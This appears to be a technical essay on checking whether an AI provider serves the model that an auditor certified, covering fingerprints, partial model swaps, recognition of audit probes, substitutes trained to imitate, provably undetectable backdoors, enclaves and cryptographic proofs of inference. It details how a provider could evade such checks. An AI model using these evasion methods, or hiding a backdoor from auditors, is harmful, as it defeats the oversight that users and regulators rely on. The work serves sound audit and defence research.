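Sensitive queries show that a model has changed, but not whether the change matters. Five ESF prompts flagged both 8-bit and backdoored copies of Llama 3 8B 100% of the time. Converting a model to 8-bit may be a routine way to save memory, while a backdoor gives an attacker control over some of the answers. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which presents a method for auditing hosted models, also notes that some deviations are benign engineering choices and others may break the provider's promises, and that outputs alone don't establish which.

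The size of a change in the weights doesn't determine whether the check should tolerate it. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports a weight-based similarity of 0.9979 between Llama 2 7B and a version fine-tuned on 5 million tokens of financial text. Vicuna, a chat assistant fine-tuned on 370 million tokens, scored slightly higher, at 0.9985. The weight comparisons also showed that an edit that removes refusals can be smaller than the rounding in an official quantized copy.

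Average behaviour is no better as a guide. In the CertClaim experiments, a copy that no longer refused harmful requests stayed closer to the default than some permitted configurations did. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) describes tests in which Qwen2.5-7B secretly replaced a newer model or a much larger one, and the acceptance rate in a standard evaluation stayed at 100%. It also notes that changes to the system prompt, tools or retrieved documents leave the model unchanged, so a fingerprint of the model can miss them. Any of these changes could affect a safety finding. For example, if an auditor found that an agent could not send money without approval, giving it a new payment tool could make that finding false.

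A measure tied to the audited property is more informative. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by their refusal vectors, lists of numbers that represent refusal inside each model. Two jailbroken variants had a similarity of about 0.5 to their originals, while unrelated models scored below 0.1. A score of 0.5 is high enough for an owner to tell where the variants came from. It is also well below 1, the score of an identical model, so an auditor can see that the refusals may have changed. But this comparison requires access to the weights and provides little information about properties other than refusal.

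One workable definition counts a change as material to a finding if repeating the auditor's test on the changed model could lead to a different conclusion. Quantization might then be immaterial to a finding about refusals but material to one about accuracy in arithmetic. This definition misses changes that the test can't detect. If a quantized copy complies with none of 1,000 harmful requests, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 0.3% of similar requests (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%). But the result is almost no evidence about whether the copy has a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase.

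### A list of permitted changes or a new audit each time

One policy is a list of permitted configurations like CertClaim's, limited to those the auditor has tested. The provider can then switch to a listed 8-bit copy when demand is high, and the auditor can treat any departure from the list as a breach without arguing about its importance. The list should name particular files and settings rather than types of change, because a type such as "quantization" covers many different copies, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that someone can introduce a backdoor through compression itself.

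Lists grow quickly, though, since three levels of precision, four system prompts and two reasoning modes make 24 combinations. Testing each change separately takes less work, but it could miss a system prompt that prevents harmful answers at full precision but not in the 4-bit copy. A long list also gives a substitute model more configurations to resemble.

The alternative is a new audit after any change. This avoids having to predict which edits are harmless, and it suits findings about rare, severe behaviour, where a small edit could matter and a short retest would probably miss it. It also covers accidental faults, which nobody would put on a list of permitted changes. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that worsened Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to one model.

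The main objection is the number of audits the rule would require. Eight lasting changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days amount to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, and that count excludes brief changes and those that B3IT missed. Most of the endpoints ran inexpensive models, so the rate may differ for leading ones. A full safety audit can take months, and the certificate would then often lapse before the next audit was finished. The rule could also make users less safe by discouraging a provider from fixing a dangerous flaw promptly.

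For most deployments, it seems better to keep a short list of tested versions and have the check react to anything else. After an alarm, the provider would have to explain the change, and the auditor would repeat the tests whose results the change could affect. An urgent fix could go live at once, with the affected audit findings marked as provisional until the retest. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, the list should perhaps contain only the exact configuration that the auditor examined. The auditor can safely limit the retest to certain findings only if they know what the provider changed, and a sensitive fingerprint doesn't reveal that.

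## How could a provider pass the check with a different model?

Most published error rates for these checks come from tests on substitute models that nobody had designed to pass. A provider trying to deceive the auditor can choose which model answers each request and can also adapt the substitute to pass the check.

Deliberate attacks on a biometric system aim either to avoid a correct match or to cause a false one. A person on a police watchlist wants the camera not to match them with their own photograph, while a person travelling on a stolen passport wants it to match them with somebody else's. Similarly, a thief who sells access to a stolen language model wants to avoid a match with the owner's fingerprint, while a provider who has replaced an audited model wants the replacement to pass as the audited one.

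*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) shows that a thief could bypass ten ownership fingerprints, most of them completely, while keeping the model useful. Impersonating an audited model may be harder, because a thief only has to spoil the features that the owner looks for, which many different changes will do, while an impostor has to reproduce the audited model's features closely enough to fall within the threshold. But even a fingerprint that no thief could remove wouldn't rule out a substitution, because it would also survive in a fine-tuned copy of the audited model.

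The provider also has an advantage over a passport thief, because it usually holds the audited model and can use it to answer whenever that would help.

### Swapping only some requests

Suppose the provider sends each request to the substitute with probability ε. By the same reasoning as for repeated comparisons, the chance that at least one of the auditor's k probes reaches the substitute is

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

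If the provider uses a different model for 1% of requests, 100 probes have a 63% chance of including at least one answered by that model, and 300 probes have a 95% chance. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/ε probes, where ε is the fraction of requests sent to the different model. That is about 30 probes if the fraction is 10%, and 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

The formula assumes that the provider decides at random, separately for each request, whether to swap the model, that probes are as likely to be swapped as other requests, and that the auditor can tell when an answer came from the substitute. Any of these assumptions can fail. If the provider swaps the model for 1% of its customers instead of 1% of requests, an auditor with one account has a 1% chance of getting an answer from the substitute, however many probes they send. They would need about 300 accounts for a 95% chance. A provider that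 switches models only at busy hours causes a similar problem.

A provider could use a substitute model for only a fraction ε of its answers. It is usually impossible to tell which model wrote a single answer, since both could have produced it. Comparing averages doesn't solve this, because the genuine answers dilute the difference. If P is the genuine model's distribution of answers and Q is the substitute's, the endpoint's distribution is (1 − ε)P + εQ. This differs from P by ε(Q − P), so its squared distance from P is ε² times the squared distance between P and Q. For example, if the substitute writes 10% of the answers, the squared distance is 1% of what it would be if the substitute wrote them all.

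*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. Its test offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one the model picks. The test repeats each of 20 situations 50 times and compares the choices with the reference model's using the maximum mean discrepancy. It distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models and never rejected a model compared with itself. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini answer some of the requests under GPT-4o's name. The third column of the table uses the measured distances at 0% and 100% and calculates the others from the ε² rule.

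| Share answered by the real GPT-4o | Squared distance (× 10⁻⁵) | Expected from dilution | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7 | 6.7 | Rejected |
| 20% | 4.5 | 4.6 | Rejected |
| 40% | 2.9 | 2.9 | Rejected |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.2 | Passed |
| 70% | 1.2 | 1.3 | Passed |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | Passed |

GPT-5.4-mini passed as GPT-5.4 once the real model answered 40% of requests. Wang and colleagues argue that having to run the real model this often limits the benefit of cheating. It does, but a provider who can pass while sending half its traffic to a cheaper, unaudited model still saves a good deal of money, and its users get half their answers from a model that nobody checked.

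*API-TAIL* looks for individual odd answers instead of a shift in the average. The auditor needs the weights of the claimed model, and the method works in three steps:

1. Feed each returned answer through the claimed model and calculate how surprising each token is, s = −log(probability). Subtract the surprise H that the model would expect on average at that point, add up the differences, and divide by the standard deviation: z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ².
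2. Choose the one temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to about zero. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, so this step removes much of their effect.
3. Count the answers that still have z above 3, and flag the endpoint if there are too many. The limit comes from running the claimed model locally in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

Suppose an answer has 25 tokens, each with an expected surprise of 1 and a variance of 1. If its total surprise is 42, then z = (42 − 25)/√25 = 3.4, and the answer counts as odd.

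The tests covered 26 ordinary honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any of them. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using less than $0.16 in API charges and a few minutes of GPU time. The older maximum mean discrepancy and rank-based tests, calibrated on the same configurations, detected none of the 10% swaps in *API-TAIL*'s comparison.

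| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Answers | 5% swapped, 200 requests | 10% swapped, 200 requests | 25% swapped, 200 requests | 10% swapped, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | Short | 29% | 83% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
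| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

All three settings below 69% involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same model. With 200 requests and a 10% swap, the auditor receives about 20 swapped answers on average and is practically certain to receive some. But the endpoint failed the short-answer test only if at least eight of its answers looked odd, and the previous release's answers rarely did. When the previous release was served from the developer's own platform, its long answers were almost undetectable even when they made up a quarter of the total, but the same release from another host was much easier to catch. How a provider serves the substitute can therefore matter as much as which substitute it chooses. The difficulty of detecting an older release is a problem for auditors because many providers already have one.

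Lu and colleagues tested larger swaps with CertClaim, which checks coding agents against a list of authorised configurations. When a substitute handled half the traffic, CertClaim detected 88–100% of cases with one batch of tasks, depending on the claimed model, and all of them with four batches. When the substitute handled about a quarter, it detected 71–100% with one batch and 87–100% with four. None of these studies tested a swap as small as 1%, so the 300-probe figure is based only on the formula.

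### Recognising the probes

A provider that can spot the probes can pass the check without relying on chance, by using the audited model for those requests alone.

Something similar has reportedly happened in advertising. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching the company's advertisements. Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements it found. As a result, the service looked cleaner to the regulators than it was.

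Godinot and colleagues allow for recognition with a number q, the chance that the provider fails to recognise a check query. Applied to swapped requests, the sampling formula becomes

1 − (1 − qε)^k.

When a provider swaps in a substitute model for 1% of requests and the auditor sends 300 probes, the chance that at least one probe reaches the substitute is 95% if the provider recognises no probes, 78% if it recognises half, and 26% if it recognises nine in ten. The chance is also 95% if the provider swaps every ordinary request but recognises 99% of probes.

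The probes most sensitive to small changes are often the easiest to recognise, as in the experiments with image classifiers. Lu and colleagues had the same problem with language models, because CertClaim's separate probes lack the agent's usual tools and therefore look different from the rest of the traffic. They simulated a provider that used the real Qwen3.5-27B to answer half the requests in one set of these probes. Detection fell from 100% to 15% for the 4-bit copy, and to 10% for a copy edited to preserve the model's behaviour. CertClaim still detected every substitute that also behaved differently on the coding tasks, such as the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

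The coding tasks can be much harder to spot. Lu and colleagues gave a simple text classifier ten leaked audits and tested whether it could recognise others. It recognised at least 99.6% of audits built from invented tasks while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary sessions. It recognised at most 1.1% of audits built from real bug reports in the same software projects that other customers were working on, which is no better than guessing, and giving it 300 leaked audits barely helped. CertClaim separated substitutes from honest services perfectly on these realistic tasks. An auditor can therefore hide the coding tasks, which catch most substitutes, but the closest derivatives of the audited model are detected mainly by the part of the check that is hard to hide.

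### Training a substitute to imitate the audited model

A provider could also try to make the substitute look more like the audited model. The easiest way is to add an instruction to the system prompt, but Wang and colleagues found that this made the substitute less similar. They told GPT-4o-mini to behave like GPT-4o, and added a summary of GPT-4o's tool choices and then some worked examples. The squared distance between the two models rose from 6.4 to 8.2 (× 10⁻⁵). For GPT-5.4-mini posing as GPT-5.4, it rose from 5.8 to 10.5.

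Further training worked better, but only in situations the model had been trained on. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on the tool choices of the larger Qwen2.5-7B in 48 situations. The small model passed the check in those situations (p = 1.00) but failed in 12 new ones (p = 0.013). The researchers conclude that the imitation doesn't carry over to unseen probes, and recommend that auditors keep some probes private and replace them regularly.

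The advice is sound, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from one pair of models, and with a p-value of 0.013, the substitute would have passed if the auditor had tested at the 1% level to avoid false accusations. A provider could also train the substitute on thousands of situations instead of 48. More varied training would make it resemble the audited model more in general, until it behaved similarly within a tolerance. Even then, the auditor's findings about rare behaviour might not hold for the substitute.

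The same risk applies to a twin network. If the provider knows the auditor's probes and has a copy of the embedding network, it can train the substitute to reduce its measured distance from the audited model. Keeping both the probes and the network private makes this harder.

A provider can, without any training, serve the substitute in whichever permitted configuration brings it closest to the audited model. Lu and colleagues detected 97.5% of such attempts against Qwen3.5-27B, all of those against Qwen3-Coder and 90% of those against Devstral. Every miss for Devstral was a merged model. These rates depended on requiring all the evidence to fit the same configuration. When they instead matched each kind of evidence to its own best-fitting configuration, detection of the 4-bit Qwen copy fell from 100% to 67%, and detection of a 6-bit Devstral copy fell from 100% to 33%.

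### Backdoors that no query can find

The hardest substitute to catch would be a copy of the audited model that behaves differently only on inputs that no probe covers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that such copies can exist. In the paper's definition, a backdoored classifier comes with a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can flip the classifier's answer by slightly changing an input. For example, a lender's model might approve any loan if the applicant changes a few digits of the requested amount in the right way.

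A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure A can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones:

|Pr[A accepts an honest model] − Pr[A accepts a backdoored model]| ≤ a negligible amount.

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, which the attacker can set. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if the difference is negligible for every efficient A that can only send queries, and white-box undetectable if it is negligible even when A can read all the weights.

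The black-box theorem covers every training procedure for classifiers with two possible answers, and for models that predict a number in a fixed range. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs that assumption too. In a result closer to an auditor's situation, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that someone who can query both the original model and the backdoored copy still can't feasibly find a single input on which they differ. The copy's weights, however, may reveal that it has a backdoor.

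Suppose a check that reads only outputs flags the original model 5% of the time and the backdoored copy noticeably more often. Running the check would then be an efficient way to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. So the check must flag the backdoored copy about 5% of the time too, whether it uses a twin network, a statistical test or any other efficient method. The theorem doesn't cover language models, which write long and partly random answers, but it would be unwise to assume they are easier to check.

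The white-box theorems are stronger but apply to far fewer models. One covers random Fourier feature networks, which have a single hidden layer of cosine units with random, untrained incoming weights. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (high-dimensional grids of points) are hard to solve, and much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. The other covers networks with one hidden layer of random units that replace negative totals with zero. It assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few variables in noisy data (the sparse PCA problem). Under these assumptions, no efficient test can tell a backdoored model of either kind from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights. Developers train every layer of a language model, so these results don't apply directly to language models. Goldwasser and colleagues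 present the results as a proof of concept.

Even the white-box theorems don't rule out detection by an auditor who has kept a copy of the audited model, because they concern whether a model looks like one that honest training could have produced. This auditor can instead check whether the deployed model has the same parameters as the copy, and a backdoor added after the audit changes some of them.

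| What the auditor can examine | Backdoor added after the audit | Backdoor already in the audited model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the endpoint | Can be impossible to find | Can be impossible to find |
| Weights of the served model only | Sometimes visible; provably hidden in two kinds of simple network | Sometimes visible; provably hidden in two kinds of simple network |
| Weights of the served and the audited model | The files differ | The files match, and the backdoor may stay hidden |

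The comparison has to be exact, or nearly so, because the backdoored copy is closely related to the audited model and would pass a check based on an ancestry score. But a difference between the files doesn't prove there is a backdoor, since harmless rearrangements of the weights also change the numbers. And if the provider has retrained the model for a legitimate reason, the auditor has no reference for the new version.

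If the audited model already contained the backdoor, the identity check's result is correct, but the audit failed to catch the backdoor. Further training doesn't reliably remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same answers but doesn't change under ordinary training steps. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the auditor knows roughly how large a change the attacker makes to the input.

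A provider who only wants to save money has little reason to use a backdoored copy, because it costs as much to run as the original. A cheaper model will normally differ from the audited one on many ordinary inputs, so probes have a fair chance of finding the difference. Undetectable backdoors matter more if the auditor fears sabotage, or a model that someone can secretly switch to harmful behaviour.

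### Switching models after the audit

Repeating an auditor's earlier questions is a weak way to check a model, even when no cryptography is involved. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that may replace its model after an audit as long as the new one gives the same answers to the audit's queries. The auditor knows what type of model the platform uses but has no copy of it. The audit measures demographic parity, the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions.

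Suppose a lender has 1,000 possible applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. The auditor checks 50 from each group and finds that the model approves 25 of them in both. The lender then switches to a model that gives the same answers for these 100 applicants but approves the other 450 in group A and rejects the other 450 in group B. Approval rates are now 95% (475/500) in group A and 5% (25/500) in group B. If the auditor repeats the original queries, the new model's answers will all match the old ones.

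The gap could equally be 90 points in the other direction, so the audit leaves a range of 1.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. The main theorem gives this range for any platform whose type of model can produce every possible pattern of answers:

range = 2 − (share of group A that the auditor queried + share of group B that the auditor queried).

In the example this is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8. The formula depends only on the numbers of queries, not on which applicants the auditor chooses, so under this assumption no selection method beats picking applicants at random.

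Godinot and colleagues also tested linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees on three tabular datasets. They trained these models with about 500 combinations of settings and queried a tenth of the data each time. The better a type of model could fit random labels, the more room it left for manipulation, and on two of the datasets the most flexible types came close to the maximum range of 2. Language models are far more flexible than any of these, so the limit probably applies to them too.

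An auditor with a reference copy of the original model can ask new questions and compare the answers. In the example, the lender's switch changed the decision for 450 of the 1,000 applicants. If the auditor ran the original model on ten new applicants, chosen at random, and compared its decisions with the lender's, the probability of finding at least one difference would be 1 − 0.55¹⁰, or 99.7%. An auditor without the weights can get part of this benefit by collecting extra answers during the audit and keeping secret which ones they will use later.

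### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues offers a partial remedy for regulators who can require a provider to cooperate. It keeps the provider from learning which answers count:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate inputs.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which prevents it from changing the answers later.
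3. The auditor picks some of the inputs at random and fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.

The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit. Fetching an answer takes about 0.03 seconds from a 128-mebibyte database and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte one, so most of the extra work is running the model on the candidates.

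The protocol addresses a weakness in fairness audits. Suppose the gap between two equal-sized groups is one percentage point above the legal limit. If the provider knows the 400 audited inputs, it can pass by falsifying two answers. If the auditor secretly draws the 400 from 2,000 candidates, the provider must falsify 220 answers to have a 95% chance of passing, according to the paper's formula. The auditor can also include a few inputs whose true answers they know. With five of these, and an 80% chance that the provider fails to recognise each one, the probability of catching the provider rises from 2% when it falsifies two of 400 answers to 37% when it falsifies 220 of 2,000.

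The comparison probably overstates the benefit. The proof shows that 220 false answers are enough for a 95% chance of passing, but not that the provider needs that many. Ten would bring the gap among all the candidates down to the limit and give roughly an even chance of passing. Ten in 2,000 is the same proportion as two in 400, and the chance of detection depends on the proportion. The larger set makes cheating easier to detect only because a provider who wants to be sure of passing has to falsify more than the minimum. In simulations on three datasets, the protocol often roughly doubled the probability of detection. That probability stayed very low, even with 50 known answers, on a dataset of social media posts where the smaller group was 8% of the candidates.

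The provider could pass an identity check based on this protocol by running the audited model on every candidate and serving a different model to the public, since it knows that the whole candidate set is for the audit. The known answers are the only defence against this, and they help only if they come from the service that the public uses. The auditor could collect them through ordinary customer accounts, before the provider sees the candidate set, and compare them with the answers that the provider later commits to. If a classifier always gives the same input the same answer, one mismatch would show that the public service and the audit used different systems. Language models vary their answers, so the auditor would again have to compare distributions. Godinot and colleagues also worked out the protocol in detail only for classifiers with two possible answers.

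## What can hashes, attested hardware and proofs add?

A provider can pass an output check with any model that answers the probes like the audited one. Checking a hash of the model's files would detect such a substitution, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same cryptographic hash.

A digital signature adds evidence of who vouches for the file. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In April 2025 Google announced the first stable version of a library for signing AI models, which it released with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The library works with Sigstore, a set of tools that ties each signature to the signer's login identity, so developers don't have to guard a key for years. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log. Google recommends checking the signature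 whenever someone transfers a model, such as by uploading it to a public repository or building it into an application. An auditor could sign the audited checkpoint in the same way.

Hashes and signatures show whether two files are identical, but not which file was used to answer a request. A provider, such as one of the cloud services that VerIDeep was designed to check, can report the signed file's hash while answering users with another model.

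### Remote attestation

To tie the hash to the answers, something outside the provider's control has to record which files the server loads. In remote attestation the processor does this, using a protected area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The enclave encrypts its memory and shuts out the rest of the machine, including the people who run it. A check has four steps:

1. As the enclave starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
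2. The processor signs the measurements with a secret key built into the chip. The signed report also contains an encryption key that the enclave has just generated.
3. The user's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, and compares the measurements with the published values for the approved software.
4. If they match, the user's software encrypts the prompt with the enclave's key, so that only the approved software can read it.

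The measurements cover what the enclave loads at start-up, but the server usually reads the weights from disk afterwards. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to models running in enclaves, says it closes this gap with a tool called Modelwrap, which splits the model's files into blocks of four kilobytes and hashes each block. It then hashes the hashes in groups of 128, and repeats this until a single root hash remains, forming a Merkle tree. The root hash is one of the start-up settings that the processor measures. Whenever the server later reads a block, the operating system hashes it, follows the tree up to the root, and returns an error if the result doesn't match. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks, but checking one takes only five hashes.

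Tinfoil reports that the hash tree adds about 0.8% to the model's size and that loading from a fast disk takes about 80% longer, but that answers are no slower once the weights are in the GPU's memory. The company prefers this method to checking a signature once, because a malicious host could change the disk after the check. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the tool is open source, and anyone can compute the root hash of a public model. Users of a private model can see only that the root hash stays the same, so an auditor with access to the weights would have to confirm that the hash matches the audited checkpoint.

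In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run the audit itself in an enclave. The provider sends the model and the auditor sends the tests, both encrypted, so neither party sees the other's material. The enclave runs the tests, signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the tests to the result, and publishes the statement in a log. When the provider deploys the model, a new enclave hashes the weights and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the log. Every answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

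An enclave can also quantize the model and sign a statement that the smaller copy came from the larger original. This would let an auditor accept the quantized copy without repeating the conversion. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that a provider could audit the quantized copy and then deploy the original, on the grounds that the copy is a valid approximation. But the signed statement doesn't show that the audit's findings hold for both versions.

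Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's enclaves, which have no GPU. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mainly because ordinary processors run language models slowly. The enclave reduced speed by about 10%, but it required a larger machine, which roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as five times, but they did not measure this.

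The guarantee also depends on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite successful attacks that use side channels (traces such as timing that leak secrets), actively interfere with the enclave, or make two memory addresses point to the same place. Manufacturers can revoke trust in affected versions, but only after somebody discovers the flaw. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's white paper on its H100 GPU excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the GPU's protection. This matters because a dishonest provider may have the machine in its own building. Users must also trust the manufacturer, which in the prototype was Amazon, the company that also ran the servers.

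Attestation protects only people whose software checks the report. A provider could send everyone else to an ordinary server running a different model, and an auditor whose software checked the report would find nothing wrong.

### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment Com(W), a short string that fixes the weights W without revealing them. After answering a prompt x with y, it computes a proof π that weights matching the commitment produce y from x. The user then runs

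Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π),

where A is the model's architecture, and gets "accept" or "reject". If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

The user can check a proof without repeating the calculation because random tests can expose errors with much less computation. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, P and Q, gives R. If each table has 4,096 rows and columns, repeating the multiplication by the standard method takes about 69 billion steps. The user can choose a random list of numbers v and check whether P(Qv) = Rv, which takes about 50 million steps. If the user and provider both calculate modulo a prime p, a wrong R passes with probability at most 1/p. Modern proof systems apply the same idea to every operation in the model, and use commitments so that the user doesn't need the tables.

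In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a system called FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* described another. The figures for FlashProve below come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and from Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
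| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters, all used |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds (44 per second) |
| Cost relative to ordinary serving | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one core |
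| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Tokens checked | One by default | Every token in the reply |

The relative costs have different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is cheaper. At public GPU prices, a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts the proving time of published systems at roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Sable is near the bottom of that range, and FlashProve's rate works out to about 0.009 seconds per token.

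The last two rows of the table show serious limits for an auditor. About 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a model's weights, so Sable suits only open models. By default, FlashProve checks only the token that should follow a given stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of words or detect when a provider has cut a reply short. Its designers have computer-checked proofs that the protocol is sound, but, as Pogorelec reports, they warn that the paper, the checked protocol and the program that runs may not match exactly.

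Both systems also prove statements about an altered copy of the model. Ordinary serving uses rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can change with the software and the number of requests handled together. A proof needs a calculation with one exact result, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and scored 81.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. The auditor should therefore examine the whole-number version, and the provider has to serve it.

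Gong, Liu and Li (2026) emphasise in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof ties an answer to whatever weights the provider committed to, and they show that those weights can amount to a small model padded out to look like a large one. Somebody therefore has to establish that the commitment is to the audited weights. Anyone can do this for an open model by recomputing Sable's commitment from the published files. For a closed model, the auditor could demand a proof with every answer during the audit. If those proofs used the same commitment as the proofs later given to users, the auditor would know that the same weights produced both sets of answers, without ever having seen the weights.

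Gong and colleagues describe services that return answers immediately and compute proofs only for answers that somebody selects for audit. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as an answer, proving one answer in 1,000 adds about 5% to the total computation. By the sampling formula, proofs for 300 randomly chosen answers have a 95% chance of exposing a provider that swaps the model for 1% of requests. As in an oblivious audit, the provider doesn't know in advance which answers will be checked, but here they can be answers that real users received. The selection must be random and happen after the answers are returned, and the auditor must treat a missing proof as a failure.

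### Recomputing a sample of answers

An auditor who has the audited weights can rerun selected answers instead of asking for proofs. But two machines running the same model can get slightly different results, because rounding makes a result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001 exactly, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Even a tiny difference between two GPUs' activations would make the hashes of those activations completely different.

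One solution is to allow a tolerance. In TOPLOC, as Solberg describes it, the auditor checks a special kind of hash made from selected features of the activations. The auditor runs the model on the same text and tests whether the features are close enough. This takes much less computation than a proof, but a derivative model whose activations stay within the tolerance will pass. Another solution is to make every machine do the calculation in exactly the same way. Several parties can then run the same request and resolve any disagreement by repeating the calculation, but at least one of them has to be honest and hold the weights.

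Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that checks of this kind work well if the auditor has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed used to choose words. Ordinary customers of a closed model don't have the provider's private material, though a regulator might obtain it. Song also describes laundering, in which the provider generates an answer with a cheaper model and then runs the audited model over the finished text to produce genuine activations. The auditor therefore has to check the choice of words as well as the activations. If the seed is fixed in advance, the auditor can work out which word the audited model would have chosen at each step, allowing for near-ties.

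Song's own design combines recomputation with proofs. The provider runs its normal software, records the numbers that pass between parts of the calculation, and commits to them. It then proves that randomly chosen parts are correct to within rounding error. Each check starts from the recorded inputs to that part, so rounding errors can't build up from one layer to the next and the tolerance can stay narrow. In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks failed.

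The chance of catching a faulty calculation follows the same sampling formula as for swapped requests. The default setting uses 315 tests, divided among three groups. It needs that many because a provider could otherwise retry until the random choices missed its errors. These tests guarantee detection only if at least half of the calculation in a group is wrong, so a provider could skip just under half of the work in every response and might not be caught. Lowering the limit to one tenth takes 2,073 tests and about 6.6 times as much computation for proving. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as quantizing the whole model or routing requests to a smaller one, affect more than half of the calculation. That is plausible for a provider trying to cut costs, but somebody who wanted to remove refusals could change much less of it. The design is also at an early stage, since one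 proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

### Secrets held by the auditor

Some methods need neither special hardware nor proofs, and rely on information that the auditor keeps from the provider. In AuthPrint, Yao and Juarez do this for image generators. The auditor secretly picks a sequence of positions in the image, for example 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a picture 256 pixels square. During certification, the auditor trains a network to predict the values f at those positions from the whole image. The predictions r are accurate for images like those in training, but get worse when the images come from another generator. The auditor accepts an image if the average squared error,

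e = (1/32) ‖r − f‖²,

is below a threshold. Users submit images to the auditor's service and receive only "authentic" or "not authentic".

In the threat model, the provider answers honestly during certification but may cheat afterwards. The provider has the certified model and knows how the method works, but does not know the secret positions or the network. Yao and Juarez set the threshold so that 95% of genuine images passed. With 32 secret positions, the check accepted no images from four altered versions of a face generator. For Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts, it accepted more than 80% of images from older versions when the prompts varied, but fewer than 5% when a single detailed prompt was used. It also accepted many images from a face generator quantized to six bits, even though their quality was clearly worse.

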